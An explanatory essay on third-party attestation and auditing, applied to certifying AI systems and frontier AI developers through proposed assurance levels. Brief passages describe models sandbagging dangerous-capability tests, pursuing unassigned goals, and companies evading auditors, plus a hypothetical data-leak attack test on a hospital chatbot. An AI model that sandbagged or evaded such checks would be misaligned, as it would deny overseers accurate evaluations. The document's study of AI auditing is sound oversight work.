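# Third-party attestation and assurance as a model for certifying AI systems

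## Audits, ratings, security certificates and product tests: who vouches for what

In third-party attestation, an outside party examines something for people who cannot examine it themselves, signs a statement on whether it meets stated criteria, and is accountable to some degree for that statement. Accounting firms do this for company accounts, and testing laboratories do it for kettles and phone chargers. Companies, researchers and governments now ask whether this could work for AI systems and the companies that build them.

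Third-party attestation exists because sellers usually know more than buyers. A manufacturer knows where it saved money on the wiring, but the customer sees only a closed plastic case. If customers cannot tell a careful manufacturer from a careless one, they will not pay extra for care, and the careful manufacturer either lowers its standards or loses business. Economists call this adverse selection. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) describes the same danger in the market for the most capable AI systems, where a responsible developer pays for safety work and a less cautious rival can make similar claims for less money.

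Publishing more information solves only part of the problem, because some information is confidential for good reason and most readers could not interpret it anyway. An attestor, the firm or person that signs, can read the confidential material and publish only a conclusion. Brundage and colleagues recount how industries adopted outside checks in different ways. American aviation leaders championed the Air Commerce Act of 1926 because they thought aeroplanes would not reach their full commercial potential without federal action on safety. Approval of medicines before sale became mandatory only after the sulfanilamide disaster of 1937, in which a drug killed over 100 people. A government does the approving in both cases, whereas company audits, credit ratings, security certificates and many product safety tests depend mainly on private firms.

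### The parties to an attestation and its parts

Accountants who examine something other than past financial results follow the international standard ISAE 3000, reproduced in the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *Assurance Engagements other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (2022). Testing laboratories, inspectors and certifiers take their terms from ISO/IEC 17000, *Conformity assessment* (2020). These two documents supply most of the vocabulary.

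An attestation typically involves three parties. ICAEW, a professional body for accountants in England and Wales, lists them as the responsible party, the users and the practitioner, which is the accountants' word for the attestor. For example, if a warehouse company tells hospitals that it kept their vaccines between 2 and 8 °C all year, the company is the responsible party because it answers for the storage, the hospitals are the users, and a firm that checks the claim and signs a statement about it is the attestor. Often, the responsible party itself hires the attestor.

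The attestation has four parts. Its subject is the storage of the vaccines. Its criteria are the temperature limits and the rules for measuring them. Its evidence might include sensor readings, calibration records and what the attestor saw on visits. Its conclusion is the signed statement on whether the storage met the limits.

ISAE 3000 requires criteria that are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral, understandable and available to the users. The attestor must weigh the quantity and quality of the evidence, including any that contradicts the claim. If the client's restrictions would prevent the attestor from reaching a conclusion, the attestor must decline the job unless the law requires it to accept. The written report must identify the criteria, summarise the work, describe any significant limits on what can be measured, and carry a signature and date. After that date the attestor has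 no duty to keep checking, but it must respond if it learns of facts that might have changed the report.

Under ISAE 3000, an attestor who cannot give a favourable conclusion can give a qualified one (the storage met the limits "except for" two days in August), an adverse one (it did not meet them), or a disclaimer, which means that the attestor could not get enough evidence to conclude anything. In the ISO/IEC vocabulary that certifiers use, an attestation is a statement that the subject has been shown to meet the requirements, so a warehouse that failed would have no certificate. A reader can therefore learn about failures from an accountant's report, but usually learns only about passes from a certifier. ISO/IEC also note that an attestation does not by itself give anyone a contractual or legal guarantee. The signer's accountability has to come from elsewhere, such as a contract, professional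 discipline or the law.

Accountants use "attestation engagement" more narrowly than the ordinary sense of attestation, for cases where someone else, usually the responsible party, has already measured the subject and the attestor checks the result. If the attestor does the measuring, accountants call it a direct engagement. Both end in a signed conclusion for others to rely on.

### Reasonable and limited assurance

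Assurance is the justified confidence that an examination gives its readers. Attestors usually offer it at two levels, reasonable and limited. For reasonable assurance, the attestor does enough work to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then gives a positive opinion, such as that the warehouse kept the vaccines within the limits in all material respects. "Material" means large enough to matter to the users. For limited assurance, the attestor does less work, accepts a higher risk of error, and reports only that nothing came to its attention to suggest that the claim was materially wrong.

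For reasonable assurance at the warehouse, the attestor might test whether the sensors and alarms worked, check a large sample of daily readings and obtain delivery records from outside the company. For limited assurance, the attestor might interview the staff and scan quarterly averages for anything odd. Those averages could easily hide a weekend cooling failure. A limited assurance report must include a warning that the assurance is "substantially lower" than in a reasonable assurance engagement.

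Neither level of assurance is a guarantee. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants text adds that the level ordinarily cannot be expressed as a number, and it leaves the attestor to decide, using professional judgment, whether a limited examination is of any use to its readers.

### Who checks, and who checks the checkers

ISO/IEC vocabulary also classifies checks by who performs them. In a first-party check, the provider examines its own product. In a second-party check, the examiner has a user's interest in the product, as when a customer inspects a supplier's factory. ISO/IEC also counts checks by consumer groups and regulators as second-party. In a third-party check, the examiner is independent of the provider and has no user's interest. Independence here means freedom from the provider's control, so a consultant who works on a company's behalf and under its control performs a first-party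 check, even if the consultant is not an employee. The definition does allow a third-party examiner to be paid by the company it examines.

AI researchers often use these words more loosely. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) count as a third party anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys a system, which could include employees in another department. They use "assurance" for constructive work throughout a system's life and "audit" for a more retrospective and punitive check. Accountants, by contrast, treat an audit of company accounts as one kind of assurance.

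A declaration is a provider vouching for itself, while a certification is an independent outsider vouching for a product, process or organisation. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes accreditation as an assessment of whether an organisation can carry out certification, testing or inspection competently, impartially and consistently. In the United Kingdom, a national body called UKAS accredits these organisations.

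Anthropic (2025), the developer of the Claude models, announced that Schellman Compliance had certified its AI management system against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations govern AI. Schellman was itself accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board, an American body. Schellman vouched for Anthropic's management system, and the board vouched for Schellman's competence to judge such systems, but neither vouched for any model. Some certifiers hold several accreditations for the same standard. BSI (2026), a British certifier, has them from American, British and Dutch bodies. The chain has to end somewhere, and an accreditation body's authority may come from a government, contracts or merely acceptance in the market.

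### Four institutions

In a company audit, an outside accounting firm checks the annual accounts that management has prepared against accounting rules, then signs an opinion on whether they present the company's finances fairly. The company pays the auditor, and shareholders and lenders rely on the opinion, mostly without meeting the auditor. Company audits have their own international standards, separate from ISAE 3000.

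A credit rating grades how likely a borrower is to repay a debt, with AAA as the highest grade. The rating agency writes its own criteria and issues the rating under its own name, and the borrower usually pays for it. Investors use ratings to decide what to buy and at what price. Of the four, ratings fit the model of attestation least well, because a rating is a forecast and nobody can check whether it is right at the time the agency issues it.

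Security certifications help businesses judge whether a software supplier can keep their data safe. The supplier may hire a certifier to examine its security management against the standard ISO 27001, or an accounting firm to report on its controls under SOC 2, an American reporting scheme for service companies. The supplier pays, and its business customers read the certificate or report. Anthropic lists both among the credentials for its commercial products.

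In product safety testing, a manufacturer pays a laboratory to test samples against a published safety standard. If the samples pass, the manufacturer may put the laboratory's mark on the product, and shops and shoppers rely on that mark. The law does not always have to require certification. Brundage and colleagues cite the American testing organisation Underwriters Laboratories as evidence that companies will seek and pay for it when people avoid uncertified products.

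| Institution | Subject | Criteria | Who signs | Who usually pays | Who relies on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company audit | A company's accounts | Accounting rules | Accounting firm | The company | Shareholders, lenders |
| Credit rating | A borrower or a debt | The agency's own methods | Rating agency | The borrower | Investors |
| Security certification | A supplier's security management or controls | A security standard or reporting scheme | Certifier or accounting firm | The supplier | Business customers |
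| Product safety test | Samples of a product | A safety standard | Testing laboratory | The manufacturer | Shops, shoppers |

In every row the examined party usually pays, and the people who rely on the result seldom choose the examiner.

### What an AI attestation could be about

An attestation about AI could cover any of three things. The first is a model, the trained system itself, such as the one behind a chatbot. The second is an application that someone builds on a model by adding instructions, data and connections to other software. The third is the company that develops the model, including its security and how it decides what is safe to release.

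Examiners have assessed models, applications and company management. Government institutes in the United Kingdom and the United States have tested models before release, and Brundage and colleagues report that developers fixed safety problems the tests revealed. Kim and colleagues tested their method on two applications: a tool that tags business documents in a large private firm and one that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance. Schellman's certificate concerned a company's management.

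A favourable conclusion about a company, a model or an application does not carry over to the others. A well-run company can release a faulty model, and a sound model can end up in a badly built application. Brundage and colleagues also note that a model can do harm even if the company that built it never releases it, and tests of public products would miss that harm. They consider an audit of a business that builds on someone else's model or system fully credible only if an auditor has examined that model or system too.

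AI developers already publish a good deal about the safety of their own models. A system card accompanies a new model and describes the developer's tests and their results. A safety framework sets out which dangers a company will test for and which safeguards it will apply. Both are first-party statements, or declarations in the ISO/IEC sense. Outside testers may contribute findings to a system card, but the developer still writes it, and in a survey of practice up to December 2025, Brundage and colleagues found that some cards did not name the outside evaluators. First-party statements are valuable because the developer knows things about its model that nobody else does. Outsiders were freer of the developer's conflict of interest, but most got only the access that ordinary users have.

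The UK government counted over 524 companies in the UK's AI assurance market, which added about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. Third-party firms made up a relatively small part of that market. The government considered the quality of the market's products and services unclear, and technical standards for judging AI systems were still being developed.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed with the White House in December 2026 to hire external safety auditors by the end of that month. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. The companies have until 31 January 2027, a month after the hiring deadline, to put minimum internal standards for their safety controls in place. The companies would therefore set their own audit criteria, and an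 auditor could start work before those criteria are settled.

There are four competing views on whether and how to apply the older model to AI. The first is that private auditors should examine AI developers as whole organisations, under public oversight. The second is that outside bodies should certify AI systems as products before anyone may sell them. The third is that the job should go to insurers, who lose money when things go wrong, and to government-licensed private regulators. The fourth, held by sceptics, is that the public should not rely on private attestation for AI at all.

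Work on third-party attestation is divided over five questions. Does the threat of liability make attestors careful? Can examiners be honest when the companies they examine pay them? Do the results of testing one sample apply to the product people later use? Does a certificate cover what its readers rely on it for? How much can even a careful and honest examiner establish about an AI system?

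## What a signed attestation adds to an analysis

In a hypothetical test, a firm makes 1,000 attempts to trick a hospital's appointment chatbot into revealing another patient's records, and four succeed. The firm could publish these results as a research report or use them to support a signed opinion.

In the research report, the testers would describe the four leaks and how they happened. They might add that all four came late in long conversations, that a persistent attacker would probably do better, and that the developer should change how the chatbot stores earlier messages. They could leave readers to decide whether the chatbot is safe enough to buy. A document like this is an analysis, which means its authors examine evidence and report what it shows without taking on a legal or professional duty to the people who rely on it.

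The firm would address its signed opinion to the hospitals that are thinking of buying the chatbot. It would name its criteria, such as an industry standard that allows at most five leaks in 1,000 attempts using a listed set of tricks. It would state that version 3.2, which it tested between 1 and 14 March, met the standard in all material respects. The firm would have to do some extra work before signing, such as confirming that version 3.2 is the one on sale. Even so, the hospitals would learn less about the chatbot from the opinion than from the research report, but they would gain a definite answer from a firm that stands to lose something if the answer is wrong.

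### What the signer can lose

A definite answer matters because other people can show that it was wrong. If the firm signed a pass and the hospitals then found 40 leaks in 1,000 attempts with the same tricks, they could point to the sentence that misled them. They could not refute a researcher who wrote that the chatbot "may carry some residual risk".

The firm would also owe at least some of its readers a duty of care, a legal obligation to work with reasonable skill. If it breached that duty, those readers could claim damages for their losses. Courts have often kept this group small. In 1931 the American judge Benjamin Cardozo warned against exposing accountants to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". *AI Gatekeepers* (Langenbucher, 2026), a survey of the law, reports that German law still limits auditors' duty of care to direct contractual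 relationships. Many people who rely on an opinion therefore have no easy claim against the signer.

An attestor keeps working papers that record what it tested and why it reached its conclusion, and regulators can inspect them. Audit regulators do so regularly. *Why Do Auditors Fail?* (Coffee, 2019) notes that in 2017, members of an international forum of audit regulators found deficiencies in 40% of the audits they inspected. A company auditor also needs a licence to practise, which a regulator can revoke, whereas anyone may publish a test of a chatbot.

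Damages are worth little if the signer cannot pay them. Large audit firms can pay substantial sums. In 2018 an American trial court awarded $625.3 million against PwC for failing to detect a $2.3 billion fraud at Colonial Bank. Insurance against claims of that size is scarce, and *Securitizing Audit Failure Risk* (2007) describes how audit firms cover themselves through affiliates they own.

Many industries produce both kinds of document. The table pairs an analysis with an attestation on a related subject.

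| Analysis | What readers learn from it | Attestation | What the signer vouches for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities analyst's note | Forecast profits, and whether the shares look cheap | Audit opinion | The accounts present the company's finances fairly |
| Penetration test report | How hired hackers got into a system | SOC 2 opinion | The supplier's controls met stated criteria |
| Laboratory report | Measurements of the samples supplied | Certification mark | The product meets a safety standard |

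The analysis can serve as evidence for the attestation. A certifier may use the laboratory's measurements, and an accounting firm may read the penetration test. Poor analysis also has some consequences for whoever produced it. A penetration tester has a contract with the client and could face a claim for careless work, and an analyst whose forecasts keep failing will lose readers. Coffee counts securities analysts among the gatekeepers of the financial markets because investors rely on their reputations. An attestation adds accountability for one particular statement, to people who may have had no part in hiring the signer.

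### Why anyone should believe a paid signer

Legal scholars developed gatekeeper theory to try to explain why investors would trust a signer paid by the company it examines. In *The Mechanisms of Market Efficiency*, the American law professors Gilson and Kraakman (1984) argued that an investment bank has a role whenever a company sells shares to investors who cannot cheaply check its claims. The bank's reputation would suffer if the shares turned out worse than promised, so investors can treat its involvement as a credible signal. A new company has no such reputation and in effect borrows the bank's.

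Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should hold people liable for misconduct that they did not commit or chiefly profit from, but could have prevented. Gatekeepers, in his sense, can stop a wrongdoer by refusing to cooperate. For example, if a company needs an audit opinion to sell its shares, an auditor can block a fraudulent sale by refusing to sign it.

Coffee, a law professor at Columbia University, emphasizes vouching more than the power to block. He describes a gatekeeper as a repeat player who vouches for someone with a stronger motive to deceive. An auditor has built its reputation over decades and many clients, and would be foolish to risk it for one client's fee. Frank Easterbrook, an American appeals judge, reasoned the same way in 1990 when he wrote that it would be "irrational" for accountants to join in a client's fraud.

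The theory assumes that concern for reputation will not keep companies honest, so it is unclear why the same concern would keep auditors honest. Partnoy made this objection in *Barbarians at the Gatekeepers?* in 2001. The usual reply is that gatekeepers have less to gain from misconduct than their clients do and more to lose, but the size of those gains and losses varies from case to case. Partnoy argued that a rational gatekeeper would weigh the short-term gain from an inaccurate certificate against the long-term loss if investors found out.

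### When a false signature pays

Partnoy's comparison can be written as an inequality. A knowingly false signature pays only if

*G* > *p* (*L* + *R* + *S*)

where *G* is what the signer gains, *p* is the chance that someone exposes the falsehood, *L* is the damages the signer would then pay, *R* is the profit it would lose as clients left, and *S* is the cost of official sanctions such as fines or the loss of a licence.

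Suppose an auditor would gain $2 million by signing false accounts, because the client would otherwise go elsewhere. Exposure would cost the auditor $30 million: $12 million in damages, $15 million in lost business and $3 million in sanctions. Signing has a positive expected payoff only if the chance of exposure is below 2 ÷ 30, or about 6.7%. At 5%, the expected loss is $1.5 million, which is less than the gain, but at 10% it is $3 million, which is more.

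The sum should include only losses that the signer bears itself. If the client has promised to reimburse any damages, *L* drops out and exposure costs the auditor $18 million. At a 10% chance of exposure, the expected loss is then $1.8 million, and lying is profitable again. Partnoy reports that companies generally make this promise to investment banks, and that the banks rarely pay damages for securities fraud. Insurance can have the same effect unless the insurer charges careless firms more. Guaranteeing compensation to victims can therefore weaken the signer's reason to be honest.

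The other terms change with the law and the market. In *Understanding Enron*, his article on the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, Coffee argued that gatekeepers' expected liability for going along with managers fell during the 1990s while their expected benefits rose. Companies then had to correct their published earnings more often, as the inequality would predict. Barnett (2011), in *Intermediaries Revisited*, gives a reason to expect *R* to be small in mature markets, where a few certifiers tend to dominate and clients find it costly to switch and hard to judge quality. *R* can even have the wrong sign if the managers who choose an auditor prefer a lenient one, because a reputation for leniency then brings in business.

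The inequality covers only deliberate lies, and many wrong opinions come from attestors who believed what they signed. The court awarded damages against PwC because it had missed the fraud at Colonial Bank, and did not find it liable for lying. A similar calculation applies to how carefully a firm tests. Suppose another $200,000 of testing would cut the chance of missing a serious fault from 4% to 2%, and half of all missed faults come to light at a cost of $30 million each. The extra testing saves the firm an average of 0.02 × 0.5 × $30 million, or $300,000, so it is worth doing. If only a quarter of missed faults come to light, it saves $150,000, and a firm that cares only about profit will skip it.

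Some deceptions would fool even a careful auditor. Partnoy cites managers at Aurora Foods, an American food company, who allegedly disabled the auditors' software and kept a second set of books. Penalties cannot make an attestor find a deception that no reasonable amount of work would have revealed.

The people in a firm also have interests that differ from the firm's. If 500 partners shared the $30 million loss equally, each would lose $60,000. With a 10% chance of exposure, the partner in charge of the dishonest client would expect to lose $6,000, far less than a $200,000 bonus for keeping that client. A partner about to retire has even less to fear from lost business. Langenbucher notes a contrary argument, that large audit firms are harder to corrupt because partners share income and liability and so have reason to watch one another. Sanctions on the individual, such as a ban from the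 profession, address the problem more directly.

The most serious difficulty for AI is that *p* may be too small. A false opinion is exposed only if the fault does harm, somebody notices the harm, and somebody traces it to what the attestor signed. If the chances of these three steps are 50%, 40% and 25%, then *p* is 5%, which is too low to deter the auditor in the example. Investors know at once to look at the audit when a company with clean accounts goes bankrupt, but a patient whose records leak through a chatbot may never find out. Langenbucher reports the same criticism of gatekeeper theory in general, which is that the market cannot reliably observe the failures of many kinds of gatekeeper, even afterwards.

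### When AI does the analysis

Accounting firms already use AI for much of the analysis behind their opinions. Alkan (2026), a business journalist, reports that EY's audit platform processes more than 1.4 trillion lines of accounting entries a year, and that in April 2026 EY handed part of this work to AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with some independence. EY expects agents to support every stage of an audit by 2028. KPMG is moving from checking samples to analysing all of a client's data.

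In March 2026, the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), published what it called the first guidance from any audit regulator on generative and agentic AI. In its announcement, *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026), the FRC says "the human auditor is always accountable". According to its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance factsheet*, the firm and the engagement partner, who leads the audit, "retain full responsibility". Mark Babington, a senior FRC official, said "You can't blame it on the box" in Scottish Financial News' *Auditors told they cannot blame AI for failures*.

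The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) describes three ways an AI tool can damage an audit. The tool may produce wrong output, for instance by inventing or omitting information. The auditor may misuse sound output. Or the firm's methods may let auditors treat the output as stronger evidence than it is. In one of the FRC's examples of misuse, a tool searches contracts for leases and summarises those sections, but the auditor takes the result for a summary of the whole contracts and misses other obligations. In another, the auditor treats the output of a risk assessment tool as a conclusion, and so as a basis for signing, when the firm meant it to inform the auditor's judgement.

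The guidance leaves it to each firm's professional judgement how much to test a tool. It assumes that a firm will approve a tool for a particular use, and suggests that the firm may want to approve it again if an update materially changes its performance. Firms usually cannot examine the training data or inner workings of a model they buy, so tests of its output matter more. As another safeguard, people can review the tool's output by reading the original documents or forming their own view to compare with it, and the FRC warns them against trusting a machine too readily. The FRC allows a firm to accept a higher risk of faulty output than with the method the AI replaces, if the audit as a whole becomes less likely to miss a material error.

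A partner cannot reread a trillion accounting entries, so making the partner accountable does not ensure that anyone has caught the AI's mistakes. Partners have always signed for work done by junior staff, but they had once done that work themselves. The head of the Dutch association of IT auditors told Alkan that junior staff will increasingly judge machine-produced findings rather than carry out the procedures themselves. Future partners may therefore answer for work they never learned to do by hand. The threat of penalties gives them a reason to demand good tests of the tools, but someone still has to develop those tests.

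Other professional bodies also treat AI as a tool that the auditor must control. The American Institute of CPAs has warned firms that AI can distort evidence and judgement unless they strengthen supervision (Bacudo, *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors*, 2026). The IAASB, which sets international auditing standards, has begun a series of four guides on managing the quality of AI tools (Umesh, *IAASB issues initial guidance on AI tools in audit quality management*, 2026). The FRC has since added a warning that an auditor may compromise its objectivity if it shares what its AI has found with the company under audit (Wraight, *FRC sets out independence risks when auditors share AI-derived insights*, 2026).

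An AI system cannot at present be the attestor, however good its analysis. A hospital could not collect damages from a model, because the model owns nothing, and no regulator could strike it off a register of auditors. *L*, *R* and *S* in the inequality would therefore all fall on somebody else. A developer that promised to pay for the model's mistakes would itself be the attestor, as would an accounting firm that adopted the model's conclusion as its own. A legislature could in principle give an AI system legal standing and require insurance for it. That would provide money for victims, but it would deter false opinions only if the prospect of loss changed what the system did. A model's statements about its own reliability also cannot replace an outside check. The Accounting Today opinion article *AI cannot audit itself, and the profession knows why* compares them to a company's claims about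 its own accounts, which an auditor is hired to check.

As AI makes analysis cheaper, a larger share of an attestor's fee may pay for accountability, because the damages for a wrong opinion do not fall with the cost of the analysis. Scottish Financial News reported that KPMG pressed its own auditor, Grant Thornton, to accept a lower fee, arguing that AI makes the work cheaper. A partner at EY told Alkan that he expects audit firms to move from hourly rates towards prices that depend partly on risk.

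### What people will not sign

Liability hurts readers by narrowing what people are willing to write. Partnoy complained that law firms spent "untold hours" investigating share offerings and then gave "extraordinarily narrow" statements in their legal opinions. The same could easily happen with the chatbot. The researchers guessed that a persistent attacker would do better than they had. A cautious lawyer would strike that sentence from the signed opinion because it is a guess, lies outside the criteria and could invite a claim, even though it might be the most useful sentence in either document for a hospital's security staff.

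Fear of lawsuits can also distort the work done before signing. Partnoy argued that gatekeepers carry out costly procedures because a record of diligence protects them in court, whether or not investors learn anything from it. Langenbucher reports a related concern that auditors who face heavy liability may urge clients to spend more on compliance than it is worth.

The FRC's guidance on AI shows that an analysis can be useful even when nobody takes responsibility for it in this way. The guidance describes in detail how AI tools fail and how audit firms might catch the failures, but on its second page the FRC disclaims liability to anyone who relies on it. The FRC used an AI tool to produce the web version of the accompanying factsheet, where it warns readers that no human has checked the conversion and that they should not rely on it as authoritative.

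An author who doesn't sign an attestation can be frank at little risk, but also risks little by being wrong or by flattering the company that gave access to its system. Readers of an unsigned analysis therefore have to judge the methods and the author's record for themselves. A large hospital with its own security experts could do that, and might learn more from the research report than from a signed opinion. A small clinic without such staff could use little more than the pass or fail, and would need to know who is accountable for it.

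## The case for auditing AI developers

A clinic that buys a chatbot depends on both the company that sells it and the company that trained the underlying model. A fault in that model can affect every product other companies build on it, and a repair can benefit them all. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to concentrate on frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. Auditors would examine each developer as a whole, as financial auditors do. They would check whether its safety and security claims are true and judge its systems and practices against relevant standards.

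The proposal has more than 40 authors, who do not all endorse every claim in it. Some work for organisations that could gain business if developers adopted it. METR and Apollo Research test AI models, UL Solutions tests and certifies products, and the AI Underwriting Company has proposed a standard for insuring AI.

### Why auditors would need inside access

AI developers want to release products quickly, so managers may press a safety team to test less or approve a model early. People who work closely together may also keep their doubts to themselves. An independent auditor would be free of these pressures, and with access to confidential material, it would have evidence that most outside testers lack.

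Brundage and colleagues expect tests of public products to reveal less as models improve. A developer may keep some systems for internal use and withhold details of its safeguards that criminals could exploit. A capable model might also deliberately do badly on tests for dangerous skills, which researchers call sandbagging, and its answers alone might not reveal it.

Companies in other industries already show secrets to outsiders under controlled conditions. Before a merger, for example, a separate team may read the other company's confidential documents. Its members then take no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. AI auditors could similarly work on the developer's premises or on monitored laptops.

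One audit could also serve many organizations. Hospitals and government agencies would not each have to investigate the same model, and insurers would get data they need to price the risk. Auditors with inside access to several developers could compare them and pass on good practices. These benefits depend on most developers taking part. If careless developers stay out, an accident at one of them could damage trust in the whole industry.

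Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors to government ones because governments struggle to hire and keep enough experts and to keep up with new models. They also want to avoid concentrating power in governments, which will already regulate AI and use it for national security. Under their proposal, governments would still set minimum requirements for auditors' competence and independence, and punish auditors whose work was negligent or misleading.

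### What an audit would cover

The audits would cover four categories of risk:

- **Misuse**, such as criminals using a model for fraud, cyberattacks or weapons.
- **Unintended behaviour**, such as a model deleting important files or pursuing a goal that nobody gave it.
- **Information security**, including theft of the model or of users' data, and sabotage.
- **Emergent social phenomena**, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot or conversations that encourage self-harm.

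Brundage and colleagues compared these categories with the latest 300 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm involving AI. The categories covered every entry except those that did not involve frontier AI, such as accidents with self-driving cars, and those with minor consequences, such as invented citations in a textbook. The comparison can show only that the categories fit past harms. Brundage and colleagues deliberately left out slow changes to society, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI, and concentrated on harm that an auditor can link directly to what one company did or failed to do.

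The auditor would judge a developer against regulations, industry practice and the developer's own safety policies. Financial auditors have detailed accounting rules, but Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AI auditors do not yet have generally accepted criteria with enough detail. They also acknowledge that existing laws mostly require developers to have a safety policy without specifying much of what it should contain. A developer that promised little could therefore pass an audit easily. To reduce this risk, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to choose their own tests and measures of success. Industry bodies have also begun to offer guidance, such as Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), which gives auditors procedures for checking the controls at companies that develop, train and distribute models.

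### Why the model is not enough

An auditor can assess a model correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion about the company that developed it. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it can happen.

An auditor may examine only a developer's best-behaved system. The developer usually has many models, including research versions and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. Readers would learn nothing about the others from a favourable report on the main chatbot.

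The system may also change after the audit. A developer could leave the model unchanged but connect it to a search engine, loosen a filter or rewrite its standing instructions, and any of these could make the system more dangerous.

An AI system can be unsafe even when each of its parts is safe. A model that refuses a harmful request in one chat might still help with it across several, or when other software lets it carry out a long series of steps. Conversely, strong controls can make a risky model safe to use.

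Finally, a developer whose public product is well protected may still guard its secrets poorly. If thieves copy the model from a poorly guarded server, they can run it without any of the product's safeguards. At least two frontier developers have had research secrets stolen.

To avoid these errors, the auditor would examine the models and the software around them together with the computing hardware and the way the company makes decisions. Hardware records can expose activity the company has not mentioned. If a large amount of computing power is unaccounted for, the company may have trained a model in secret, or may not know what its own staff are doing. Knowing who wrote a safety document, and what they stood to gain, helps the auditor decide how far to trust it.

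*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) similarly concludes that a company's own auditors get the most direct evidence of dangerous abilities from testing a model, but that audits of systems and governance cover more and stay valid for longer.

A drawback of a wide scope is that it relies more on auditors' judgment. Two laboratories can count leaks from a chatbot and compare their totals, but two auditors could easily disagree about whether a company has a good safety culture. Brundage and colleagues want independent watchdogs to measure how often auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. Until someone does, it will be hard to tell how much an opinion on a whole company depends on the auditor who wrote it.

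### The four AI Assurance Levels

Readers also need to know how thorough an audit was. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). A higher level means the auditor saw more and took less on trust, not that the company is safer. In principle, a very thorough audit could conclude with high confidence that a company's safeguards are poor. The table gives their January 2026 estimates, which they describe as very uncertain.

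| Level | Duration | What the auditor can examine | Rough cost | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | One system and some internal documents | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Key systems, internal records, staff in several departments | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Any system, process or decision | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment |
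| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything, including hardware and surprise inspections | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, with heavy investment |

At **AAL-1**, the auditor sends requests to several versions of one system, can read the reasoning the model writes before answering, and can switch off some safety filters. It also reads a limited set of internal documents, interviews key staff, and takes most of what the company says at face value. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. This resembles limited assurance in accounting. The audit should catch obvious failures of safeguards and dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal. It would miss abilities that take more skill to reveal, undisclosed systems, and anything the company deliberately hides. Brundage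 and colleagues concede that some other professions would not call such a short examination an audit.

At **AAL-2**, the auditor relies mainly on evidence it gathered itself. It reads training and testing logs, records of decisions and incident reports, and asks staff how the company makes decisions in practice. It repeats a sample of the company's own tests and checks that the model it examined is the one customers use. It could then conclude that the test results were genuine and that the company followed its own rules when it released a particular model. Such an audit should catch sloppiness and selective reporting. The auditor still assumes that its samples are representative and that nobody is deceiving it, so it could miss a hidden system or a sophisticated fraud.

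At **AAL-3**, the auditor can inspect anything, including the inner workings of every model, and follows major decisions as the company makes them. It would verify every important part of the company's safety case, the structured argument that its systems are safe enough. Monitoring software tracks changes in the models and the use of computing power. The auditor could conclude that the company has done no undisclosed training above an agreed size. That conclusion still depends on the monitoring software working properly and on at least one of the auditors being honest and competent.

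At **AAL-4**, the auditors assume that a determined, well-resourced company is trying to cheat them. They use records that reveal tampering, take apart sample chips, make unannounced visits and offer rewards to whistleblowers. Several teams work separately so that one compromised team cannot spoil the result. Brundage and colleagues take this level from arms control, and suggest that the United States and China might one day use it to check each other's compliance with an AI safety agreement. An AAL-4 audit could still fail against a completely new method of evasion.

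They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible, partly because it is hard for an auditor to prove that a company has shown it everything. AAL-1 and AAL-2 audits can catch mistakes and carelessness but offer little protection against deliberate deception, so they are most useful to readers who already think the developer is basically honest.

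An audit's conclusions can go out of date quickly at every level. Brundage and colleagues therefore want an AI audit to lapse, or drop to a lower level, when something important changes. Auditors might review a company's decision-making once or twice a year, check again after each major release or serious incident, and use software to monitor the settings that change every day. The industry has not yet agreed how large a change should trigger a new audit.

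### How far practice has moved

At the end of 2025, most outside assessments of AI were one-off tests of a model, and developers often updated their systems without letting the testers reassess them. Brundage and colleagues did find a few early examples of assessments that were closer to audits. They count METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage among the first AAL-1 audits. Outside reviewers also examined OpenAI's safety work on its gpt-oss model, and OpenAI and Anthropic assessed each other's systems. The AI Evaluator Forum published a standard under which evaluators disclose conflicts of interest and may not accept a fee that depends on the result.

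The White House took up the idea on 29 September 2026, when President Trump and executives of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a two-page document with four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what the company's models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release.
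2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and ensures that the company acts on them.

Listed companies check their accounts in much the same way, with financial controls, internal auditors, an outside auditor and an audit committee. The accord is closer to company auditing than to product testing, because the outside auditor examines a company's controls and does not approve individual models. Mascellino lists a narrower set of risks than the four categories above. They include cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems, but not emotional dependence on chatbots.

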